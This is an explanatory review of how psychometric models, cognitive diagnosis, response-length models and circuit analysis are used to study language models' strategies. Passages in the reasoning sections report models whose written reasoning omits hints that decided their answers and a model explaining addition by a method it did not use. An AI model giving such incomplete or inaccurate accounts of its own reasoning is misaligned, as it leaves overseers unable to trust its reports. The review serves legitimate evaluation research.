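The prompt's format can greatly affect how many problems a language model solves. Llama 3 8B, for example, solved many more of Naganna and colleagues' multiplication problems when they were written as Python code than when they were written in symbols. If the data included each language model once per format, a mixture model might find a "code" class and a "symbol" class, and every language model would belong to both.

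Language models are also much less independent of each other than people usually are. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models came from a public leaderboard, where anyone can submit a slightly modified version of an existing model. They included only 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size.

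According to a formula from survey statistics, n test-takers in groups of m provide about as much information about an item's difficulty as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent test-takers, where ρ is the correlation between two group members' answers to the item. Forty models from four families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, therefore provide about as much information as seven independent models.

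Families can also differ in which questions are hard for them. Paquin and Jain compared models of similar ability from different families, with Llama models as the reference group. They found moderate or large differences in difficulty on 30% of the items for Yi models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. A mixture Rasch model might well sort such models into classes by family. The families could be using different mechanisms, but the differences may also come from their training texts, because a question is easy for a model that has memorised the answer.

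### Forty models and a thousand items

Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 items to 40 language models and fits a mixture Rasch model with two classes. The difficulties in each class must average zero, so each class has 999 free difficulties, for a total of 1,998. Each item has 40 answers, so if the classes are equally large, the researcher must estimate each difficulty from about 20 answers.

Even if the researcher knew each model's class and ability, the estimated difficulty of an item with a 50% success rate would have a standard error of about 0.45 in each class, and the difference between the two classes' difficulties would have a standard error of 0.63. If the classes didn't differ at all, about 110 of the 1,000 items would still seem at least one unit harder in one class than in the other. In practice the researcher also has to infer the classes from the same answers. The algorithm searches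 for the division of the 40 models that makes the differences as large as possible, so chance differences look even more convincing.

Rost's way of avoiding assumptions about ability isn't practical here either. It estimates what share of each class gets each possible score, and a test with 1,000 items has 999 scores between none right and all right. With only 40 models, the researcher would have to assume that the distribution follows a bell curve or some other simple shape.

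Human tests usually have many people and few items, such as Rost's 869 adults and ten items. With few models and many items, adding more items wouldn't make the difficulties of the existing ones any more certain. It makes more sense to predict difficulties from the features of the items using a theory, as Mislevy and Verhelst did for rotation. If 250 items share a feature that makes them all harder by the same amount in one class, and that class contains 20 models, the researcher has 5,000 answers from which to estimate that amount. The standard error could be as low as 0.03 if the models were independent. But the researcher has to know which feature to look for.

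### Asking one model many times

A researcher can also sample many answers to each question from the same model. With 25 answers, the researcher might find that the model succeeds about 60% of the time, instead of recording a single right or wrong. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do and shows which questions its answers vary on.

Collecting 25 answers from each of 40 models would fill 1,000 rows, but there would still be only 40 models, and all 25 rows from one model reflect the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. An analysis that treated the rows as separate test-takers could produce standard errors five times too small. It might also create a class for each model with an unusual set of weaknesses.

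Latent class analysis of repeated samples also can't detect that a model switches between methods at random, at least if the researcher asks each question in a separate conversation. The model's third answer to one item then has no connection to its third answer to another, so the analysis should find a single class, as it would for a person who switches at random.

Asking all the questions in one conversation would connect the answers. If the model kept to one method throughout each conversation, the conversations could fall into two classes. But earlier questions and answers could also influence later answers, which would violate local independence for a different reason.

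### Diagnosing models skill by skill

Of the language model studies discussed here, four use cognitive diagnosis and none fits a mixture item response model. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) and *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cover mathematics. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of accounting and finance.

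| Study | Models | Items | Skills | Who or what wrote the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Clusters of similar texts, revised using the answers |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | A language model, followed by clustering |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three benchmarks | 35 | A language model, supervised by experts |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Three human annotators |

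Liu and colleagues used the DINA model, in which a test-taker either has or lacks each skill. They first used a program to turn each question and its solution into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists. They grouped these lists into 28 clusters, treated each cluster as a skill, and asked another language model to describe it. At this point each question required exactly one skill.

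Their algorithm then estimated the skill profiles and revised the Q-matrix at the same time, starting from a 90% probability that each entry was right. An entry is therefore more likely than not to be changed if the change raises ln L by more than 2.2. That is a small increase when 2,765 models contribute to ln L, so the answers can easily outweigh the text.

The revisions don't always fit the problem. One item asks for all possible values of a + b if x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 have a root in common, where a and b are real numbers. The algorithm removed the skill of working with complex numbers and replaced it with solving equations and finding the range of a function. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two correct values, 2, arises only when the shared root isn't a real number. Someone who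 considered only real roots would find only −1 and get the item wrong.

Arda and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the skills that each question requires. This produced 13,276 different descriptions, which they merged into 100 skills. Their test model gives each language model a mastery score between 0 and 1 on each skill. It compares these scores with the question's difficulty on each skill it requires, and a neural network turns the comparisons into a probability of a correct answer. The network can't lower this probability when mastery of a skill rises. Zhang and colleagues used a similar test model. A language model proposed their skills, and experts reviewed the whole skill list and spot-checked 10% of the labels on individual questions.

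Kuang and colleagues relied most on people. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance wrote three questions for each of 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam. They agreed closely on which concepts the questions tested (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But three questions are very few for judging one concept. A language model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right for about nine of the 70 concepts, and all three wrong for another nine. The statistical model pools information across related concepts, which may reduce this problem.

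### How well do the skill profiles hold up?

Some of the reported checks are partly circular. Zhang and colleagues estimated models' skills from their answers to three benchmarks, then correlated each estimate with accuracy on the items in those benchmarks labelled with that skill. The correlation was above 0.7 on at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 of the 35 skills, and it tended to be weak for skills with fewer than ten items.

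They also compared estimates from different benchmarks, which is a better test. Nineteen skills had enough items on all three benchmarks, and for 14 of them the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair. Differences in general mathematical ability would also produce these correlations, since a strong model would score highly on most skills on every benchmark. If the skills are distinct, geometry estimates from one benchmark should correlate more strongly with geometry estimates from another than with algebra estimates from that other benchmark.

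In Liu and colleagues' study, average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The average estimated slip probability was about one half, so even language models classified as having every skill an item required often got it wrong. This may be partly because the items are hard. But the slip probability also rises when the Q-matrix omits a required skill, or when the test model treats a skill as all or nothing although language models have it to different degrees.

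Their simulations assume that the DINA model is right. In one of the harder conditions, with 1,000 items and 30 skills, increasing the number of test-takers from 500 to 3,000 raised the share of items with an entirely correct list of skills from 86% to 100%. The share of test-takers with an entirely correct profile rose only from 51% to 61%. With 2,000 items, at least 92% of test-takers had an entirely correct profile. Testing more language models therefore mainly improves the Q-matrix, while asking more questions improves the profiles.

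Real leaderboards have problems that a simulation like this doesn't. Liu and colleagues report that models based on Llama 2 answered 28.5% of the items correctly on average, compared with 12% to 16% for models based on the newer Llama 3 versions. This gap probably reflects which modified versions people submitted more than it reflects the original models. The choice of submissions can skew a family's average skill profile in the same way.

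### Do the skills describe a mechanism?

A skill list describes the skills someone needs to solve a question in the expected way. Arda and colleagues had three people judge 780 question-skill pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. This supports the labels as descriptions of the questions, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside the models, because the annotators judged only whether a question required a skill.

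The arithmetic studies in the previous section show how much the skills listed for a test can differ from the mechanisms a model uses. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond when the answer to a subtraction problem is between 150 and 180. No teacher would list this as a skill, and a language model asked to label the problem would probably write "subtraction" or "borrowing". A network that used digit circuits instead could get the same items right and receive the same skill profile.

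Better prediction doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can predict answers accurately without named skills. Arda and colleagues' skill model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time. An item response model with one ability and no skills did so 86% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simpler model learned each item's difficulty from other models' answers, while the skill model had to estimate it from the text. On new items, where the simpler model can't make predictions, a neural network with unnamed abilities reached 75% and the skill model 72%.

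The skill model did give more stable results. Its ability estimates correlated 0.96 between repeated runs. Those from the network with unnamed abilities correlated about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated them to match as closely as possible. Arda and colleagues attribute the skill model's stability to its fixed Q-matrix, which ties each ability to the same items in every run. A fixed but wrong matrix would probably also make the estimates more stable, so stability doesn't show that the skills are real.

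The profiles can still be useful for choosing which model should answer each question, since that requires good predictions but not a correct account of how the models work. Arda and colleagues used them to pick a cheap but capable model for each question, and matched the accuracy of the strongest model at about a quarter of the cost.

### Is one ability enough?

If all models found the same questions hard, two models with the same score would miss nearly the same questions, and their answers couldn't reveal different strategies. In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume this in part of their argument for a method of shortening benchmarks. They write that models matched in accuracy tend to give nearly identical answers to questions ordered by difficulty, and conclude that the six models used to choose the questions should differ widely in accuracy.

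Their formula describes each model and each question by several numbers, so two models can have equal accuracy and opposite strengths. It therefore doesn't require a single order of difficulty, and the success of the shortened benchmarks isn't evidence for one either. A 446-question version of MMLU reproduced models' full scores with an average error of 0.017, but 446 questions chosen at random would give an average error of about 0.02, whether or not the models found the same questions hard.

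Paquin and Jain tested the idea more directly by giving each model one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for the other subjects. The two abilities correlated 0.965. Using both predicted held-out answers significantly better than using one, but the gain was only 244 units of ln L over about 704,000 answers, or 0.0003 per answer. One ability summarizes most models well, but there were some large exceptions. For example, Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects.

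The correlation is so high partly because the models differed so much, ranging from 3 million to 180 billion parameters. If their general ability had varied only a third as much, while the differences specific to each subject area stayed the same, the correlation would have been about 0.75. Researchers who compare only the most capable models are closer to this situation.

A high correlation between subject areas also doesn't rule out different strategies. Some models might work out answers while others pick the option that sounds most plausible. If STEM and the other subjects contained the same mix of questions suited to each method, each model would do about equally well in both areas whichever method it used, so comparing the areas wouldn't reveal the difference.

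In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found much clearer evidence against a single ability. They studied HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers that includes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of the four relevant tests, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, and they analysed 398 of its items across 81 models.

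HarmBench has three types of item: direct harmful requests, harmful requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared test models that have a single ability with one that has a separate ability for each type. The model with separate abilities predicted held-out answers better in all five random splits of the data. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated 0.79, but ability on copyright requests correlated only 0.45 with ability on direct requests and 0.60 with ability on contextual ones.

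The researchers suggest that a model's answers to the copyright items depend mostly on what text it has memorised, not on whether it judges a request harmful. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics may pass without refusing anything, so two models could earn the same point in different ways. When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction by 0.015 units of ln L per answer, over 40 times the gain on MMLU. The models could differ by degree in several abilities, so this result doesn't show that they fall into separate classes.

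Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models matched on a single overall ability, 13 items were significantly easier for one developer's models than for the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of item, only one such item remained. Most of the apparent differences may have arisen because the overall score mixes several abilities. But the separate ability estimates come from the same items and could hide real differences between the developers' models, so the researchers don't rule out such differences.

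They warn that the groups are small and that models from one developer share training methods, so these models aren't independent test-takers. For example, if OpenAI trained all its models to refuse requests for song lyrics, the 21 OpenAI models in the data would share that habit because of one company decision. Randomly splitting the answers doesn't remove this problem, because other models from the same developer remain in the data used to fit the test model. A stricter check would leave out all of one developer's models and test whether the abilities found in other developers' models predict the omitted models' answers.

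## Do written reasoning and response length reveal a language model's strategy?

Right and wrong answers often don't show which of two strategies a person used, so psychologists also time people, track their eyes or ask them how they solved the problem. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart in language models. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, and the length of this text is easy to count in tokens.

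| Human process data | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Reasoning written before the answer | The text becomes an input to the answer, and may omit what decided it |
| Explaining afterwards | An explanation written after the answer | The model may describe a textbook method it didn't use |
| Response time | Number of tokens written before the answer | Length also reflects how wordy a model is |
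| Eye movements | Record of the image tools a model used, such as cropping | Models process most images without tools |

A child who adds by counting up takes longer on 5 + 4 than on 7 + 3, because adding 4 takes one more count than adding 3. A language model that answers in one token runs the problem through each of its layers once (a single forward pass), so two problems with the same number of tokens take the same amount of computation, however hard they are. The model can do more work on a hard problem only by writing more tokens, so the length of its reasoning shows how many steps it wrote but not how hard each one was.

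### Explaining an answer afterwards

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also compared the model's explanation of how it added two numbers with the circuit it had used. When they asked how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the circuit had combined the two pathways mentioned earlier, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

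The model probably learned its explanation from the many texts in which people explain addition, and it can learn this without using the same method to add. This is one example from an old model, but it shows why researchers can't validate an explanation just by checking that it leads to the model's answer, since carrying also gives 95.

Steps written before the answer can affect it. If the model had first written that 6 + 9 is 15, it could have read the 1 back when it worked out the tens digit. Carrying would then have been part of how it got the answer, although it might still have used the two pathways to add 6 and 9.

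### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can add a hint to a question to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what decided its answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which the hint had influenced the model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

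A Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning to produce these rates. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6% and ranked some models in the opposite order. For example, the larger of two OLMo models acknowledged more hints than the smaller one under Sonnet's scoring (81.0% against 56.9%), but fewer under the second method (71.9% against 80.2%). Omissions are clearly common, but their exact rate is uncertain.

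*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It describes an experiment that sampled many attempts at each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, this probability reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for two others. Extra attempts made little difference for two less explicit kinds of hint. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal some influences that a single attempt omits, but a mention in one attempt doesn't show what decided the answer in another.

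Written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer even when it is incomplete. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, asked vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to count up to eight shapes. Models with reasoning training were right 99.7% of the time when the shapes were separate and had different colours. Reasoning training didn't significantly help when the shapes overlapped. A model can list separate shapes by colour, but overlapping shapes are hard to pick out. We would expect this pattern if the answer depends on the written list.

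Researchers can test this dependence more directly by editing the reasoning. Suppose a model works out 348 + 274 by writing 500, 110 and 12 for the hundreds, tens and units and adding them to get 622. A researcher changes the 110 to 120 and lets the model continue. If it answers 632, the answer depends on the written steps. If it still answers 622, it either corrected the error or got the answer some other way.

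### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using the 480 puzzles in the ConceptARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers, one digit per colour, and returned both a rule and a finished grid.

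OpenAI's o3, with access to Python, got 75.6% of the grids right, while people who saw the puzzles as images got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the people's rules. In the extreme case that all of these were also wrong or unintended, the share for people would have been almost as high as o3's.

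Some shortcuts were available only to the models. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. People could not have used this rule because they saw colours, not numbers.

Other shortcuts are almost impossible to detect from the answers. One puzzle depends on which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. The two rules often agree because shapes higher in the stack hide part of the bottom one, and Beger and colleagues found that Claude's rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. To expose the shortcut, a researcher would need a stack for which the two rules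 give different answers, such as a thin cross on top of a solid square.

The stated rule matched the finished grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was right. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules reflect the models' reasoning. A match is weaker evidence when the grid is right, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying also matched its answer. It is more convincing when a model states an unusual rule and then makes exactly the mistake that the rule would produce.

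The rules also varied between attempts. Across three runs of each model on 48 test grids, a model's rules fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the grids. Any two runs agreed 66% to 71% of the time. Some of the variation may come from the classification, because two people who independently classified the same rules agreed only 85% of the time. Even so, a single stated rule is poor evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle.

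More test grids per puzzle would help separate general rules from shortcuts. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested newer open models on them. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Shortcuts that work on only some grids could produce this gap, but so could occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that used the right rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would solve all ten only about 35% of the time.

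### Reasoning length as response time

Psychometricians have long modelled answers and response times together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, with the number of reasoning tokens in place of time. Each language model has an ability θ and a speed τ, and each question has its own values for the other letters:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

ln(number of tokens) = ω − φτ + random variation

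Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so the first equation is an item response model with discrimination a. A higher b makes the question easier. In the second equation, ω is the typical log length of a response from a model of average speed, and φ is how strongly the length depends on speed. The random variation follows a bell curve whose variance differs by question.

The two equations have no terms in common, so response length affects the ability estimate only through a correlation ρ between ability and speed across models. If ρ is −0.8 and a model's speed is one standard deviation below average, the best guess of its ability is 0.8 standard deviations above average before anyone looks at its answers. The answers then raise or lower this estimate.

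Xu and colleagues collected answers from more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four mathematics benchmarks containing 600 questions. They used two prompts and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker. After exclusions, 138 remained. More capable models wrote longer responses on every benchmark. This correlation was strong throughout, and stronger on harder benchmarks.

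Including response length improved the predictions. On the 100 questions from the three harder benchmarks, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 or 0) was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for an item response model without length. But this measure favours extreme predictions. If a model has a 70% chance of success, predicting 70% gives an average gap of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30.

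Taking response length into account also made ability estimates vary about 14% less across five separate sets of 100 questions. The lower variation doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, because a model that always writes a lot will do so on all five sets. On one benchmark, including length moved a Qwen model with 14 right answers and an average of 5,922 tokens ahead of another with 15 right answers and an average of 5,168 tokens.

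The theory can't separate strategies, because it assigns each model only one speed per benchmark. Suppose one model writes 1,000 tokens for every question, while another writes 250 for half of them and 4,000 for the rest. If the questions have the same ω and φ, both models get the same speed, because their average log lengths are equal. The second model may be switching between a short method and a long one, but the theory treats the differences in length as random variation.

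Researchers could look for this with a mixture model, as Molenaar and de Boeck did with students' response times. Xu and colleagues suggest mixture modelling as future work, partly because some models write long but mistaken reasoning on hard questions. If the analysis found a class of short responses, those answers wouldn't necessarily be recalled. On the hardest benchmark, some weak models produced no valid reasoning and gave short, wrong answers, much as children on Math Garden quickly skipped problems they couldn't solve.

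### Finding strategies in the written steps

The text of the reasoning contains more information about strategy than its length does. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) developed a method that looks for strategies in unlabeled text. They tested it on six kinds of problem, including sorting, linear equations and addition, with three strategies for each. To solve 348 + 274, for example, one strategy adds the digits from right to left and carries, while another adds the hundreds, tens and units separately.

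They first trained language models on equal shares of the three strategies. They then split each model into two parts. A router reads the problem and draws a value z, which is meant to represent a strategy, and a generator writes a solution that depends on z:

P(text | problem) = average over z of P(text | problem, z)

This resembles a mixture model with z in place of the latent class, except that z is continuous. But the original model already produces all three strategies in the right proportions, so the generator can fit the text perfectly without using z. This is what happened with the standard training objective.

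Altabaa and Lafferty solved this by giving more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict. The choice of strategy usually becomes clear at one of these tokens, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Suppose the first token reveals which of three equally likely strategies a solution uses, and the model predicts each of the next 20 tokens with 99% confidence. If each token's weight is proportional to its surprisal, −ln P(token), the first token gets 85% of the total weight, compared with 5% if all tokens were weighted equally.

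To test the result, they took the z drawn for one problem and used it on another of the same kind. With the new objective, the model tended to use the same strategy on both problems and still produced valid solutions. But the meaning of z depended on the kind of problem, so the same value could stand for one strategy in sorting problems and an unrelated one in addition problems.

Analysing the text showed that the model switched between strategies. Right-or-wrong scoring could not have shown this, because all the strategies lead to the right answer. But the method has been shown to work only on artificial problems whose strategies are visible in the text. When a model writes 8 + 4 = 12 as one step, the text doesn't reveal whether it did the sum with heuristics, a helix or something else.

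### Do vision-language models rotate images?

Budny and colleagues also asked people and vision-language models whether two letter-like shapes were the same or mirror images. People took longer to answer as the angle between the shapes grew, while the models became less accurate, especially beyond 75°. Across angles up to 90°, the models' accuracy correlated at −0.88 with people's response times.

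This correlation isn't good evidence that the models rotate anything. The angles went up in steps of 10°, giving only ten data points, and any two measures that change steadily with the angle will be strongly correlated. A model that simply recognised upright letters better than tilted ones could produce the same result.

A related task gives clearer evidence of another strategy. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models an overhead view of a person in a room with a symbol, such as a 6, on the floor, and asked what the person would see. Adults take longer on such questions the more the person's viewpoint differs from their own. If models rotated the scene, the opposite viewpoint should be the hardest.

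OpenAI's o4-mini did best when the viewpoints differed most. It was right 45% of the time when they differed by less than 45°, about 30% between 45° and 135°, and 57% beyond that. A fixed rule for reversing what the viewer sees, such as turning a 6 into a 9, would work at 180° and fail at intermediate angles. Prunty and colleagues note that earlier research on GPT-4o had suggested a similar rule, swapping left and right when the person faces the viewer. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 7% as the viewpoints diverged, as it would if the model usually reported the symbol as it appeared in the image.

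Models can also rotate an image with software. o3 was almost perfect on the letter task when Budny and colleagues let it use tools that crop and rotate images. Researchers could check a log of the tool calls to see whether the model had turned a shape and by how many degrees, which is more direct evidence of rotation than a person's response times.

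## How can a strategy class be checked against the mechanism inside a model?

Geiser and colleagues called one class of test-takers nonrotators, but they could not see what those people were doing in their heads. Researchers who have a language model's parameters can disable parts of the model and see which answers change.

### What a match would require

Suppose a mixture model sorts a few hundred small networks into two classes by their right and wrong answers to addition problems. The researcher suspects that only the networks in class A have a separate circuit for the units digit. Three results would support this:

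1. Class membership predicts the mechanism. The researcher finds the circuit in class A networks and not in class B networks.
2. Disabling the circuit changes the answers that should depend on it.
3. The network's other answers survive.

Disabling any large part of a network does some damage, so the researcher also needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare a circuit with a random set of the same number and types of components:

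necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Suppose a network normally solves 90% of problems, and 80% without the random set. Without the circuit, it solves 30% of the problems that should depend on the circuit and 80% of the others. Necessity is then 0.56 for the dependent problems and 0 for the others, which is a good match. If accuracy fell to 30% on all the problems, the circuit would matter for addition in general, or for everything the network does.

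Researchers can also strengthen a mechanism. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied models that made mistakes closing brackets in computer code. Some components reliably favoured the right answer, and others often favoured a wrong one. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% without impairing their general coding ability.

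Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals can still tell it which strategy to use, as psychologists do with children in the choice/no-choice method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers in an addition problem get longer. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but not Gemini Pro, which may have used different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted all three. This supports the idea that Gemini Pro had been switching algorithms, but the prompt also made the models write out every step, which could itself have made their errors more regular.

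### One circuit for two mechanisms

Researchers must find a mechanism before they can check a strategy class against it. The usual methods score every connection between a model's components by its average effect over many examples and keep the highest-scoring ones. Because the scores are averages, the resulting circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks.

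The tasks included addition, such as 10 + 50, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given a text that places the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, and has to output what box D contains. The researchers looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5% of connections. Faithfulness here compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right answer over a wrong one. It is negative if the circuit does worse than the model with everything disabled.

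| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 15% of the connections came from the addition circuit alone, 55% from the entity-binding circuit alone and 28% from both, while 2% were new. Someone who saw only the bottom row might miss this and conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

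The result depends partly on how researchers score the connections. With a cruder scoring method, the mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. That method reproduced the general pattern in seven of nine combinations of model and task pair. High faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out a mixture, though a circuit derived from mixed examples doesn't always work for all of them.

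### Different mechanisms within a task

Rai and colleagues also wrote several versions of each task that differed in one respect, such as the number of boxes or the position of the box in question. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for seven.

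When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or two mechanisms may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but some of these failures were small. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the third of eight boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.39 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. The last box's circuit only just failed on questions about the fourth box, with a faithfulness of 0.92 compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit.

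The researchers counted a failure when the shortfall exceeded the variation they would expect from resampling the test problems. This threshold doesn't account for variation in the circuits, which could also change with the sample of examples used to find them. Circuits found from two halves of the same version overlapped by only 0.58 (the number of connections they shared divided by the number in either circuit). The seven pairs that failed in both directions overlapped less, by 0.30 to 0.48, so their circuits differed more than chance would explain.

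None of the five addition pairs failed in both directions, and every addition circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on every version tested. Llama could still add in more than one way. If it uses a bag of heuristics, a circuit with 5% of the model's connections could include most of those heuristics and work on every version.

### Sorting examples before looking for a circuit

Researchers can avoid combining mechanisms by grouping the examples first and then finding a circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. They marked the connections that together accounted for 99% of each example's total score, compressed each example's pattern into 20 numbers, and grouped similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm. The procedure resembles latent class analysis, with connections in place of test answers.

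When the researchers mixed whole tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, each cluster's circuit worked well on its own task and had near-zero faithfulness on almost all examples of the other. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, so splitting the data alone doesn't produce this pattern.

Clustering was less successful within a task. The statistical rule for choosing the number of clusters typically gave ten when there were only two or three versions, so Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to match the number of versions. Researchers with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know how many versions it contained.

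Even with the right number of clusters, the clusters were clearly informative only for the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. In those pairs, 87% to 100% of the examples fell into a cluster dominated by one version, compared with 50% by chance. Four of the seven also had circuits that clearly worked on different versions, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a boundary between the versions in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits didn't consistently show more structure than circuits from random groups.

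Clusters can also separate examples that the same circuit can handle. They perfectly separated Llama's addition problems written in symbols from those written in words, yet the circuit for each format had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on the other. The clusters probably reflected how the model read the problem more than how it added. Not every change in format had this effect, since the clusters didn't separate entity-binding texts with commas from those with full stops.

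Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses because the scores may not reflect the mechanism accurately and the clusters depend on choices such as how many to form. They tested these hypotheses by keeping one cluster's circuit and disabling the rest of the model. A stricter test would disable only that circuit and check that the model fails on the cluster's examples but still solves the others.

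### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

A model can also give many different answers to the same question. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers. A second list estimated how strongly different features of the model's activity as it processed the question favoured the words in the answer.

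Their algorithm looks for clusters that minimise

cost = H + β × [γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_mechanism]

Each D is the average distance between the answers and the centre of their cluster. H measures how finely the clusters divide the answers:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of cluster k, weighted by how probable its answers are. Raising β produces more clusters, and raising γ gives meaning more weight.

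Splitting a single cluster into two equal halves raises H by ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.5, the split is worthwhile only if the combined distance in the square brackets falls by more than 1.39. With β = 1, a fall of 0.69 is enough. The researcher's choice of β affects the number of clusters, much as the choice between AIC and BIC affects the number of latent classes.

For a question about who sang a song, the algorithm found three clusters with β = 0.5, five with β = 0.75 and nine with β = 1. The three clusters at β = 0.5 differed in style, for example in whether the answer put the song's title in bold or listed a band's members. Each contained answers naming many different artists.

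These clusters are weak evidence that the model found its answers in different ways. It processes the question before writing anything, so its activity on the question is the same for all 500 answers. The estimated mechanisms can differ only because the words of the answers differ.

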